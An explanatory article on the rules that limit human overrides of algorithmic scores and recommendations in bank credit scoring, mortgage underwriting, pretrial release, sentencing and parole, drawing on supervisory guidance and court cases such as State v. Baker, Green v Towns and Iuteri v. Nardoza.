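# Procedural limits on humans overriding algorithmic decisions in credit, sentencing and medicine

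## What is an override, and what can limit it?

In 2017 a New Jersey trial judge released a defendant whom pretrial services had recommended detaining, and gave no written explanation for departing from the recommendation. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the Supreme Court of New Jersey left the release in place and sent the case back only for the missing explanation.

Lenders, courts, parole boards, hospitals and insurers use computed scores and recommendations, and they often let a person override one only if that person meets a condition, such as writing down a reason, citing a ground from a list, proving some fact or getting a superior's signature. Some of these conditions are decades old. Credit scoring models had existed for more than fifty years when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its guidance *Credit Scoring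 Models* (1997), which listed excessive overrides among the problems OCC examiners were finding.

### Algorithms and their outputs

"Algorithm" has a broad meaning in this field. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses it for everything from simple automation to artificial intelligence. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes the common core as a procedure that takes inputs, computes with them, and produces an output such as a prediction, a probability or a recommendation. A table of points that a clerk adds up by hand fits that description, as do a statistical model, a model that learns patterns from past cases, and a language model that reads a file and drafts a recommendation.

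Many of the rules on overriding developed around points tables. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter written in 2007 for the bank examiners of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, describes how one is built for credit cards. A developer takes a sample, normally of at least 1,000 past accounts that went well, at least 1,000 that went badly, and about 750 rejected applicants. The developer then looks for facts that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as time with the current employer or existing debts, and assigns points to each possible answer. A new applicant's score is the sum of the points.

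Such a sum is a score, the simplest of four kinds of output. A score ranks a case against others but does not by itself determine what to do. The most familiar American credit scores run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for lower risk, and a lender has to choose a cut-off to turn them into decisions.

A recommendation names an action, and it can differ from what the underlying score suggests. In a later pretrial case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey described the example of Hassan Travis, a defendant in the state who was charged with robbery. The state's assessment tool rated Travis 1 out of 6, the lowest level, for both missing court and new criminal activity, but recommended against release because of the charge. The rules for turning scores into recommendations included a policy choice about robbery. A judge who released Travis would therefore have departed from the recommendation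 while agreeing with the scores.

A presumptive result goes further, since it takes effect unless someone establishes a reason it should not. New York classifies people on its sex offender registry this way. A total of 110 points or more puts a person presumptively in level three, the highest. In the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Anthony* (2023), the defendant had 155 points and did not dispute the arithmetic. The remaining question was whether the court should depart from the presumptive level.

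An automatic decision takes effect without human action, as when a lender's system rejects every application below the cut-off and sends the rejection letters.

These categories describe the rule for using an algorithm more than the algorithm itself. A bank could move the same points table from any of the four categories to another without changing the table's weights.

### What counts as an override

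An override is a human decision that goes against what an algorithm's output recommends or would produce by default. Courts more often call it a departure. A score alone cannot be overridden because it does not set a default decision. A loan officer who lends to an applicant with a score of 640 is overriding the algorithm only if the bank has set a cut-off above 640.

The number of overrides depends on where the default is set. The OCC distinguished high-side overrides, in which a lender declines an applicant above the cut-off, from low-side overrides, in which it approves an applicant below it. Some banks replaced the single cut-off with a band, say from 190 to 210, sent every applicant inside it to an analyst, and left those applicants out of their override figures. The OCC thought this inappropriate and wanted banks to treat the top of the band as the cut-off, so that an approval at 200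 would count as a low-side override. The convention changes the override rate but not the analyst's decision, so the rate means little unless the reader knows which convention the bank used.

New York's registry guidelines confusingly use "overrides" for rules inside the instrument, which involve no human second-guessing. For example, a prior felony conviction for a sex crime moves a person to presumptive level three whatever their points total. When a judge disagrees with the instrument's result, New York calls that a departure.

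In US federal probation, an override can combine a policy rule with an officer's decision. Officers score each person under supervision on 15 predictors, which yield a total from 0 to 18 and one of four risk levels. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten) covers 58,524 of these assessments from 2012 and 2013 and reports overrides in 9 percent. About two-thirds of the overrides rested on policy categories, chiefly the one for sex offenders, whom judicial policy recommends placing at the highest level while an officer looks more closely. Among people whose most serious conviction was for a sex offense, 77 percent received an override. That figure mostly reflects officers agreeing to apply a general policy in place of the tool's general rule, rather than judging individual cases differently from the tool.

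The usual reason for allowing overrides is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person making the decision has and the algorithm lacks. Cohen and colleagues give this rationale for overrides in probation, saying that officers who investigate an individual can learn things an actuarial score does not capture. New York's guidelines acknowledge the same limitation in their own instrument, but add that it would have minimal value if judges departed from it in every case. The FDIC likewise says that a high volume of overrides in lending is equivalent to having no cut-off score. An institution that accepts both points will use limits to allow some overrides but not too many.

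### The limits in order of strictness

The following nine limits run roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

1. Recording only. The person departs freely and the institution keeps count. The FDIC expects card lenders to track the number and types of their overrides and how the resulting accounts perform.
2. Reason code. The person picks a standard reason from a list. Ohio SACWIS, the state's child-protection software, makes a user who raises a case to the "Intensive" risk level on policy grounds tick at least one box before anyone can approve the assessment.
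3. Written reasons. The person explains the departure in words, and no rule restricts which reasons count. The provision behind *Baker*, in the New Jersey Legislature's *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2021), is of this type.
4. Listed grounds or good cause. The reason has to be of a recognised kind. Federal probation has four such grounds, severe mental illness among them, and an officer who relies on anything else owes a comprehensive justification.
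5. A burden of proof. Someone has to establish the facts that would justify departing. Under the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Gillotti*, decided in 2014, a defendant who wants a lower registry level must show mitigating facts to be more likely true than not, while prosecutors who want a higher level must meet the stiffer standard of clear and convincing evidence.
6. A second person's approval. Under the SLO County Probation Department's *LS/CMI General/Override Procedure* (2019), a probation officer in San Luis Obispo County, California, emails a justification to a supervisor, who grants or refuses the override.
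7. A one-way override. The person can change the result in one direction only. Ohio's policy override is an example, since it leads to "Intensive" and nowhere else.
8. An override budget. The institution caps how many overrides a person or office may make. The OCC told banks in 1997 to adopt a policy on maximum override rates, guidance that it withdrew in April 2026 with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).
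9. No override at all. The OC Probation's *Custody Intake Risk Assessment Instrument* (2022), which governs the intake of juveniles in Orange County, California, sets out types of case that require detention "without exception".

The ranking is only rough, because the limits restrict different things. A burden of proof applies to the evidence in a single case. A budget caps the total number of overrides, so it doesn't constrain an officer until it runs out, perhaps before the end of the year. A one-way override rule bans overrides in one direction and may leave them unrestricted in the other. The strength of a limit also depends on how it is enforced. A supervisor who signs everything is a weaker check than a written-reasons rule backed by an attentive appeal court.

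Institutions also combine limits. Federal probation lists grounds for overrides, requires written justification for an override on any other ground, and requires a supervising officer to approve every override. San Luis Obispo County also lists grounds, such as officer safety and predatory behavior, but its procedure introduces them with the words "but not limited to". The county's list therefore guides officers without ruling out other grounds, and the supervisor limits overrides instead.

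### Judgment-acceptance rules

Some of these limits leave the decision with the person, while others, called judgment-acceptance rules, require the person to accept the algorithm's output unless a stated condition for overriding it is met.

Recording an override does not limit the grounds for it, and reason codes and written reasons usually do not either. They are usually forms of a reasons requirement, which is a duty to record why one departed. A judge under this duty may depart on any lawful ground she is willing to put in writing. *Baker* shows how little the duty affects the substance of a decision. The trial judge had to do more paperwork because the explanation was missing, but the release stood. However, a menu of reason codes becomes a list of permitted grounds if it has no entry for "other" and the software will not proceed without a selection.

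Rules that require listed grounds or good cause are judgment-acceptance rules. They impose a cause requirement, which is a duty to have a reason of a recognised kind or strength before departing from the algorithm's output. A burden of proof also imposes this requirement and adds a standard of evidence. A second-approval rule qualifies too, but its condition is another person's agreement rather than a particular fact. One-way overrides are judgment-acceptance rules in the direction where they forbid overrides, and budgets become so once the allowance runs out. A complete bar is the limiting case, in which no condition would be enough to permit an override.

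Orange County's policy is a clear example of a limit on who can override a result. Probation officers at intake are "instructed to trust the outcome of the instrument", on the grounds that research supports it and that its weights favor public safety. They may take questions to a supervisor, but only the supervising officer or a more senior manager can override the result.

Meeting the condition may not be enough to get an override, either. In New York, when a defendant proves mitigating facts that the guidelines overlooked, the court has discretion to depart from the presumptive level but may still keep it, as it did in *Anthony*.

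### Explanation and human review

A requirement to give reasons for an override differs from the duty to explain a decision to the person it affects, for example by telling a rejected borrower which facts counted against her. The duty to explain can arise whether the lender followed the score or overrode it. A reasons requirement applies only when the decision-maker departs from the recommendation, and the reasons are intended mainly for supervisors, auditors and appeal courts. New Jersey's provision applies when a court's order is contrary to the recommendation, so a judge who follows the recommendation doesn't have to give reasons under it. This makes agreeing with the algorithm less work than overriding it, an effect that a general duty to explain would not have.

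An affected person's right to human review is different from an official's power to override. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and twelve of those let the affected person request human review afterwards. Fourteen others emphasise the discretion of the official making the decision. Green points out that applicants have to invoke the right to review themselves, often after the harm has occurred, whereas an official can override a decision before anyone complains.

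A legal system can grant either without the other. A reviewer bound by a strict judgment-acceptance rule may read a complaint carefully and still lack authority to change the result. The presence of a "human in the loop" is therefore little evidence that anyone can change the result. Crootof and colleagues define the term as an individual involved in a particular algorithmic decision, and that individual may be subject to any of the nine limits above, including the last.

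### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

How strict a limit should be depends partly on the mistakes people make when they work with algorithms, and researchers have described two opposite tendencies.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Green divides the resulting errors into two kinds: failing to act because the system raised no alert, and acting on bad advice despite contrary evidence. In a study he cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

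Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm that performs better. Sunstein and Gaffe trace it to causes including a wish to stay in control, a belief that experts know things no algorithm does, and a greater willingness to forgive human errors than algorithmic ones. They are careful about when to call it a mistake, because some writers use the term even where nobody knows whether the algorithm or the human does better, and the preference may then be sound. A single override is also weak evidence of aversion, because the official may have had private information.

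A legislature worried about automation bias will want overriding to be easy, and may forbid employers to discourage it, while one worried about algorithm aversion will want conditions on overriding and will find the stricter ones attractive. The evidence gives legislatures reason to worry about both. Green reads the experiments as showing that people discount accurate recommendations and also rely on inaccurate ones, because they are poor at telling which is which. Limits on overriding can stop an official from rejecting a good recommendation, but they do nothing to make her question a bad one. By making disagreement more burdensome, they may also leave more bad recommendations in place.

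## How do lenders limit departures from a credit score?

According to the FDIC, a lower cut-off score brings a lender more approvals and revenue but also more bad accounts, so a bank estimates these effects before choosing one. The bank also has to review the cut-off as borrowers' behavior changes. In an illustration from the OCC's 1997 guidance, a score of 200 at first corresponds to 60 good accounts for every bad one, but later to only 30. The score still ranks applicants in the right order, but a loan at 200 has become almost twice as likely to go bad. The bank can respond by raising the cut-off for everyone, whereas an override changes the result for one applicant without moving the cut-off.

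### Measuring overrides

If a bank sets its cut-off score for card applications at 650, its analysts make a low-side override when they approve someone below that score and a high-side override when they refuse someone at or above it.

| Score | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 or above | 6,000 | 5,700 | 300 | 5% (high-side) |
| Below 650 | 4,000 | 240 | 3,760 | 6% (low-side) |

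These rates follow the formula the OCC recommended in 1997, which divides each type of override by the number of applicants on the same side of the cut-off. Vendors of scoring models used other definitions. If the bank divided by all 10,000 applicants, the same decisions would give rates of 3 and 2.4 percent.

Suppose that two years later 114 of the 5,700 ordinary approvals have defaulted, or 2 percent, along with 18 of the 240 low-side overrides, or 7.5 percent. The default rate for overrides is almost four times as high, but the comparison is unfair to the analysts because they were choosing among people the model already rated as riskier. If the model predicted that 10 percent of these 240 people would default, the analysts did better than the score, perhaps because they had private information. The bank may still have lost money on these loans. If its loans stop being profitable at a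 default rate of 6 percent, the analysts picked the better risks from a group that mostly should not have received loans.

Even these conclusions are uncertain, because with only 240 accounts, an observed rate of 7.5 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 11 percent. That range includes both the model's prediction and the break-even point. A small lender might need years to collect enough accounts for a clear answer.

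The bank has no default rate for the 300 high-side overrides because it never lent to those applicants. Model developers face the same gap when they include rejected applicants in a sample. According to the FDIC, they fill it by making assumptions about how those applicants would have performed, a method called reject inferencing, because lending to them just to find out would cost too much. Performance tracking can therefore show the bank that an analyst approves too many bad risks, but not that an analyst turns away good ones, since the bank sees only a refusal rate for those decisions.

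Overrides also make the model harder to test. An analyst picked the 240 people approved below the cut-off, so they are not typical low scorers. Even if they repay well, the bank can't infer that it should lower the cut-off for everyone with similar scores.

### An override from request to review

An analyst who wants to depart from a credit score first needs a permitted ground. The OCC's 1997 guidance recognised three types of override. A policy override applies a special rule that management has made for certain kinds of application. An informational override rests on facts that the model lacks, and the OCC's examples were large deposits and sufficient collateral. An analyst might use one to approve an applicant with a score of 630 and large savings at the bank. An intuitive override rests on "gut feeling". The OCC accepted that management might authorise intuitive overrides, provided that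 the bank counted them separately and measured how they turned out.

The analyst then records a reason code, in this case one for deposits. A general code such as "informational" would be less useful because it would group depositors with people who offered collateral, and the bank could not tell later which reason for departing from the score had worked.

Lenders also limit who can approve an override. The OCC told banks to set clear guidelines on who may override a score and under what circumstances, but let the banks choose who that would be. A bank might let analysts approve overrides for small credit lines and send larger ones to a manager. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, has stricter rules on banks' models. The risk management function must review a business line's overrides before they take effect, so the people who gain from making the loan do not make the final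 decision.

The approval then counts toward the bank's override rate. The OCC asked banks to set a maximum rate but did not specify a figure, and it referred banks that bought a model to the level prescribed in the vendor's manual. It judged whether a rate was excessive by the product, whether the model made decisions or only assisted people, and how recently the bank had adopted it. Rates could rise for a while as staff learned to trust a new system. In an undated answer to a reader, the trade site BankersOnline reported "word on the street" that examiners, at least at the OCC, used a guideline of 10 percent, but warned that this figure did not appear in the examination procedures.

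The last step is to track how the account performs. The OCC estimated that a borrower's creditworthiness normally becomes apparent after 18 to 24 months. The bank should then be able to report performance by reason for override. The OCC wanted overrides "not demonstrated to be effective" phased out as soon as possible, which leaves the bank to prove that they work. If the bank's 240 approvals are spread over six reason codes, each code has about 40 accounts, and a reason that does identify good borrowers could be dropped for lack of data.

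An employee can sometimes bypass the procedure by changing the model's inputs. If the analyst counts irregular overtime as stable income, the applicant's score may rise to 655, and the records will show an ordinary approval. The Central Bank of Bahrain's (2008) rules on credit ratings require banks to monitor cases where staff altered inputs or excluded variables, as well as cases where they overrode the result. Without such monitoring, a tight cap on output overrides gives staff a reason to change the inputs instead.

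### What bank supervisors require

American supervisors have given banks different accounts of what a high override rate means. In 1997 the OCC worried mainly that excessive overrides negate the use of a scoring model, although it also asked banks to check whether the model was missing something important. The 2011 interagency guidance on model risk, in the version published by the FDIC (2024), instead treated every override as a sign that the model had limitations or was in some respect not performing as intended. It said that the model often needed revision if the override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on the model.

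The two approaches lead to different remedies when, for example, depositors approved below the cut-off keep repaying better than their scores predict. A bank that considers only that overrides have exceeded the maximum will tell its analysts to approve fewer of these depositors, while one that follows the 2011 reasoning will consider adding deposits to the scorecard. The scorecard would then include information that only the analysts had been using, and most of those overrides would become unnecessary.

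Neither document is still in force. On April 17, 2026, the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin and joined the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in replacing the 2011 guidance. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention overrides, so it has no counterpart to the earlier advice on maximum rates or override performance. It does recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and it notes that documentation can help a bank track exceptions. The guidance is explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, though the agencies may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative and agentic AI, so it would not cover a language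 model that reads a loan file and drafts a recommendation.

The European Union has kept binding rules, although they concern a different use of scores. Under its Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank with supervisory permission may use its own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital it must hold. An employee who overrides a rating changes that calculation, whether or not the borrower gets a loan. Article 172 requires the bank to document when staff may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process and who approves it, and then to analyse how the overridden exposures perform, including the record of each responsible person. Article 174 requires human judgment alongside the model and asks the people exercising it to consider relevant information that the model left out. The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on estimating default risk add an override budget: the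 bank sets a maximum acceptable rate for each rating model and has to take measures if staff exceed it. (Whether a credit score can itself be an automated decision, the issue in the EU court's SCHUFA judgment, is a matter of data protection law.)

Overrides in both directions matter because of the concern with capital. An employee who improves a weak borrower's rating makes the bank look safer than it is and frees money for more lending. CBUAE's rules are perhaps the bluntest in response. Once a bank has approved a model for use, its outputs "must not be ignored", even when they don't meet commercial expectations.

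### Discretion and discrimination

Fair-lending law gives American lenders a more durable reason to limit overrides than model-risk guidance does. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any credit transaction on grounds that include race, sex, religion, national origin, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans and adds disability and familial status. A lender that treats an applicant differently on one of these grounds commits disparate treatment, even without proof that it acted out of prejudice.

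A cut-off applied without exceptions gives the lender a simple defense. The OCC reasoned in 1997 that if scores are the sole basis for granting credit, two applicants with different scores are not similarly situated, so a difference in result is not disparate treatment. Overrides weaken that defense. Suppose the bank in the example approves a white applicant with a score of 620 because she keeps large savings there, and refuses a Black applicant who has similar savings and a score of 635. If it had refused both, the cut-off would have explained both decisions. Now the bank has to explain why savings outweighed the score for only one of them.

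The appendix to the FDIC's *Fair Lending* (2025), a chapter of its manual for compliance examiners, tells examiners to start with the low-side overrides granted to a comparison group, such as white applicants. They then check whether the reasons for those approvals also applied to any refused protected-group applicant who scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring override. A single low-scoring approval can therefore lead to many more comparisons. If the bank's lowest override was at 620, examiners look at protected-group refusals from 620 upward, but one approval at 560 would add refusals with scores from 560 to 619. For high-side overrides, examiners check whether the reason for refusing a protected-group applicant also applied to anyone the bank approved with the same or a lower score.

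The bank can answer with evidence of a real difference between the applicants. The FDIC allows a lender to make an "accommodation loan" to an unqualified relative of an important customer while refusing an otherwise similar applicant from a protected group who lacks that connection, provided that an ordinary prudent institution would value the benefit of the connection. For a "character loan", the bank must identify specific facts that made the borrower a better risk. Examiners should be skeptical of "gut feeling", since it may reflect a stereotype, and should ask what event or fact produced it. An intuitive override that the OCC's 1997 guidance let a bank authorise could therefore be very hard to defend in a fair-lending examination.

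Showing that overrides are fair is even harder when many people can make them. If a bank attributes unequal results to one branch being stricter than another, it has to produce transactions showing that the strict branch was strict with everyone and that both branches served similar proportions of the protected group. Allowing only one central team to override scores avoids much of that work.

None of this limits overrides to a fixed list of grounds. Fair-lending law requires consistency, which a bank could achieve by making the same exception for every applicant with large savings. The exception would then be a new lending rule, and the analyst would have no discretion. A cap on overrides is a cruder way to reduce the risk of unequal treatment but doesn't eliminate it, because a bank allowed ten overrides a year could give all ten to white applicants.

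Bank examinations give lenders a reason to control overrides. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), which the agency's 2026 bulletin did not withdraw, directs examiners to obtain a bank's process, criteria and authority for overrides, how it documents them, and the number of each type. Examiners may also check fewer loan files if a bank has good preventive measures, such as clear underwriting standards and management monitoring of exceptions. The OCC notes that lacking such measures is not in itself a violation.

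Some banks give refused applicants from protected groups a second review, which can only override the decision in the applicant's favor. The FDIC's 2025 manual permits this if the reviewer only checks that the bank applied its ordinary standards evenly. If the reviewer applies easier standards to one racial group, the program becomes overt evidence of discrimination.

Federal supervisors have narrowed what they look for. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate business justification. The OCC removed references to the theory from its booklet in July 2025. An appendix to the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009) contained a part on disparate impact and credit scoring algorithms, but the FDIC's August 2025 version of the appendix omits that part. The change reduces scrutiny of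 scoring models more than scrutiny of the people who override them, because examiners still compare individual decisions for disparate treatment.

### Reasons for a refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to state the specific, principal reasons for its decision or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

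When an applicant scores below the cut-off, software can usually supply the reasons for refusal. One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people whose total was at or just above the cut-off. This method doesn't work for a high-side override, in which the lender refuses someone whose score passes. If an applicant passes with a score of 700 but an analyst refuses him because he could not verify his employment, the scoring system may still generate its usual list of reasons, perhaps headed by a short credit history. The refusal letter has to cite the unverified employment instead, because that was the actual reason.

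The analyst's internal reason code may also be inadequate for the letter. "Policy exception" or "management judgment" might be enough for the bank's own tracking system, but neither gives the applicant a specific reason. The regulation in effect requires reasons for high-side overrides even if the bank does not. A low-side approval on the terms requested needs no such letter, so the same analyst could approve the loan without explaining the decision to anyone unless the bank requires it.

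When an application's score falls in a gray area between approval and refusal, and the lender refuses it after human review, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons from both stages, since the score led to the review and the analyst then refused the application. Examiners at the OCC and the FDIC apply a related check when a low score exposes applicants to tougher underwriting. If an applicant fails a standard that she would not have faced with a better score, the refusal notice must explain both why her score fell short and which standard she failed.

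### Automated mortgage underwriting

Mortgage lenders must sometimes set aside an automated approval. They commonly use underwriting software that evaluates the borrower's credit, income and assets together. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a scorecard called TOTAL returns either "Accept" or "Refer". After a "Refer", the lender must have a human underwriter assess the application under the FHA's manual standards, and the underwriter may still approve it.

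The FHA's handbook for lenders has required an underwriter to downgrade a loan from "Accept" to manual review if the file contains information that TOTAL cannot evaluate, or if other facts outside the automated assessment affect whether the agency can insure the loan. It has also listed specific triggers, including undisclosed mortgage debt, a bankruptcy discharge within the previous two years, and disputed accounts with a bad payment history that total $1,000 or more. A borrower who disputes a debt may be right, in which case the credit report overstates the risk, or may be disputing it to keep it from counting, and a person has to read the documents to find out which.

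The downgrade is a mandatory override that works in only one direction. An underwriter who finds a listed fact must set aside the automated approval and review the loan manually, even if the borrower seems sound, though she may still approve the loan after that review. She cannot change a "Refer" to an "Accept" to skip the manual review. The FHA has an interest in this arrangement because it pays much of the cost when an insured loan fails, while the lender earns its fees by closing the loan.

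## What must judges and parole boards do to depart from a score or guideline?

Judges and parole boards can usually depart from a score or guideline, but the conditions vary by law. Some laws require only an explanation, while others require a good enough reason or proof of the facts behind it. Laws also differ in which departures these conditions apply to. New Jersey judges have to explain releasing a defendant against a recommendation, while New York's parole board has to explain refusing to release a prisoner with low scores.

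| System | Source of the default | Departures that need justifying | What the decision-maker must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey pretrial release | Statistical scores plus policy rules | Release orders contrary to the recommendation | An explanation |
| Virginia felony sentencing | Points worksheets | Sentences above or below the range | A written explanation |
| New York parole | Statistical scores | Denials only | The scale departed from and an individualized reason |
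| Federal parole, 1976 law | Table combining offense severity with a predictive score | Earlier or later release | Good cause and particular reasons |
| Florida juvenile detention, 1999 law | Points table | Stricter placements only | Clear and convincing reasons |
| New York sex offender registry | Points table | Higher or lower levels | Proof, to different standards |
| Federal sentencing since 2005 | Table of offense level and criminal history | Sentences above or below the range | A specific reason |

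Most risk assessment instruments that courts use are simple statistical models rather than machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. The weights in New Jersey's instrument, the Public Safety Assessment, appear to come from a regression on past cases, rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, the commercial instrument behind New York's parole scores, seems to add up weighted factors similarly, although its owner publishes little about it. Virginia's worksheets and the federal sentencing table also use points, but they produce a range of punishment rather than a forecast.

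A judge who departs from a forecast thinks the instrument has missed something about the defendant, but one who departs from a sentencing range may accept every number behind it and still find the punishment too harsh. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges can see things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but that demeanor and their own fatigue can also sway them. A rule requiring cause for a departure might stop a judge from departing because of demeanor, but a rule requiring only stated reasons would not.

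### Explaining a release in New Jersey

Under section 2A:162-23 of New Jersey's statutes, a judge whose pretrial release order is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment" must "provide an explanation in the document that authorizes the eligible defendant's release". The statute sets no standard for the explanation.

Within weeks of the law taking effect, the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division had to decide how much explanation was enough in *State of New Jersey vs. C.W* (2017). Prosecutors had charged a 20-year-old man with attempting to sexually assault a child who lived about 100 feet away. Software collected his record from state databases and scored him on nine factors, including age, pending charges, convictions and missed court dates. He received 1 out of 6 for missing court and 2 out of 6 for new criminal activity. The state's rules for turning scores into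 recommendations still produced a recommendation against release, as they did for Hassan Travis, the robbery defendant with the lowest possible scores.

The trial judge released C.W. to home detention with electronic monitoring and did not explain in the order why he was rejecting the recommendation. When the Appellate Division ordered a written statement, the judge filed one that mentioned the low scores but again did not address the recommendation. The court sent the case back for him to reconsider and left the release conditions in place while he did. It doubted that the scores were very informative, because the instrument ignores juvenile records and C.W. had one for attempted sexual assault. C.W. had also spent years in juvenile confinement, when he could hardly have missed a court date.

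The judge therefore has to address the recommendation itself. The Appellate Division normally overturns a detention ruling only for abuse of discretion, but it does not defer to a judge who fails to give adequate reasons. The duty applies even if the software automatically recommends detention for everyone charged with sexual assault, as the public defender and the American Civil Liberties Union argued. The court did not decide whether they were right. Ten weeks later, in *Baker*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey was more lenient about the remedy. It did not order the judge to reconsider, though it kept jurisdiction over the case.

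In *C.W.*, the court also held that a judge must consider a recommendation to detain and may treat it as "prima facie evidence", meaning evidence that can be enough to justify detention if it is not rebutted. The judge may also require more from the prosecutor, who in most cases must prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence. The court rejected prosecutors' argument that the recommendation creates a presumption against release that the defendant must overcome. The state's supreme court later narrowed the rule further in *State v. Mercedes* (2018), which also decided Travis's case. It held that a recommendation against release based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the statute already presumes detention for that charge, as it does for murder.

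Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023), every detention order must also include written findings of fact and a statement of reasons. A judge who receives a recommendation against release must therefore write an explanation whatever she decides, so the duty in section 2A:162-23 gives her little extra incentive to follow it. The incentive is stronger when the recommendation is for release with light monitoring and the judge is considering adding home detention.

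### Virginia's unenforceable duty

The Code of Virginia's *Use of discretionary sentencing guidelines* covers felonies other than the most serious class. Before sentencing, a judge must review worksheets that score the offense and the defendant's record to produce a recommended range. A judge who sentences above or below the range "shall file with the record of the case a written explanation of such departure". But under subsection F, a failure to follow any part of the section "shall not be reviewable on appeal".

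Virginia courts apply the bar strictly. A defendant named Hash argued on appeal that his judge had not given him the guidelines' credit for accepting responsibility, and the court held that the statute "squarely foreclosed" his argument. He could still claim that the sentence itself was an abuse of discretion, but Virginia's appeal judges uphold a sentence if it is within the trial judge's range of choice and no mistake of law influenced it. In 2023 a state senator's bill would have required judges to give an adequate explanation and let defendants appeal if they did not. According to LegiScan's *VA SB939* (2023), the bill died in a House committee.

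Court clerks send judges' explanations for departing from the guidelines to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, whose staff sort them into general categories, according to the commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*. The commission can use them to find out where judges think the guidelines are wrong, much as a bank uses reason codes. This doesn't help a defendant whose judge wrote "nature of the case" or nothing.

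Virginia also uses a risk assessment instrument within its guidelines to identify lower-risk drug and property offenders for alternatives to prison. The commission has counted a judge as following the guidelines whether she chooses the alternative or imposes the ordinary range. A judge could therefore reject the instrument's recommendation without giving the written reasons required for departing from the sentencing table.

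### Explaining a parole denial in New York

Section 8002.2 of New York's parole regulations, *Parole release decision-making*, requires the parole board to be guided by risk and needs scores. If the board denies release and departs from the scores, it must "specify any scale" from which it departed and "provide an individualized reason for such departure". The board adopted this firmer rule in 2017, two years after a prisoner's lawyer complained to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, that the board let its members use COMPAS "indiscriminately, in any manner they wish" (*Oral Argument Transcript*, 2015).

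Section 8002.2 does not require a board to explain why it released a prisoner with high scores. When the board refuses parole, a neighboring section, *Post-interview requirements and considerations*, already requires detailed and individual reasons. Section 8002.2 adds only that the board must connect those reasons to a particular part of the instrument.

The rule helped Yvette Green, who had served about 25 years for murder over the death of a child in her care. COMPAS rated her low for history of violence, criminal involvement and prison misconduct. The parole board acknowledged the low scores but denied her release, writing that it departed from them, "particularly felony violence, arrest and criminal involvement". In *Green v Towns* (2024), the Supreme Court, New York County, a trial-level court, set the denial aside and ordered a new hearing at which the board would have to release her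 or give an individualized reason for each scale it rejected.

The judge held that the board had neither specified a scale nor given an individualized reason. The second criticism is more convincing, because the board had listed three things that sound like scales but did not explain why it doubted them. It relied instead on the seriousness of the crime, which no later conduct could change. The ruling also had other grounds, including the board's failure to discuss the prisoner's education, programs and plans for release, so it is weak evidence of how much the COMPAS rule accomplishes alone.

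*Green* also shows how hard it can be to tell when a board has departed from a forecast. New York law lets the board refuse parole if release would make light of a serious crime. A board that refuses release on that ground while accepting that the prisoner is low risk has not rejected the forecast, so it arguably has nothing to explain under section 8002.2. The board in *Green* said it was departing from the forecast, but another board could reach the same result without calling it a departure. It would still have to report the scores correctly. In 2019 New York courts ordered a new administrative review for a prisoner because the board's appeals unit had described two "medium" scores as "high".

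### Good cause in federal parole

The U.S. Congress' *Parole Commission and Reorganization Act* (1976) required more than reasons for a departure. The federal parole commission used a table that gave a customary number of months in prison for each combination of offense severity and "salient factor score". The score ran from 0 to 10, with 10 for the prisoners least likely to reoffend. Section 4206(c) let the commission depart from the table in either direction "if it determines there is good cause for so doing". The commission also had to send the prisoner a written notice "stating with particularity the reasons for its determination" and summarizing the information it relied on.

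Decisions within the guideline table required much less explanation. In *Brach v. Nelson* (1979), a federal court in Connecticut held that a notice was sufficient if it listed the severity rating, the score, the time served and the range, and then stated that no departure was warranted.

The good cause requirement was fairly easy to meet. A House report on the 1976 law warned that the term could not be defined precisely because it had to cover many circumstances. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, equated it with "substantial reason" in *Money v. US Parole Commission* in 1995. The Second Circuit's *Iuteri v. Nardoza* (1984) shows how little good cause could require in practice. Mark Iuteri was in prison for a fraud of about $15,000. His salient factor score was a perfect 10, and the suggested range in the table was 10 to 14 months.

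The commission first set a release date in July 1981. Prosecutors then sent it material from the sentencing hearing that it had not seen, including allegations that Iuteri had beaten a man with a blackjack and forced a young woman into prostitution. The commission found he had done both, concluded that he was "a poorer risk than indicated by your salient factor score", and delayed his release by four and a half years, almost four times the top of the range.

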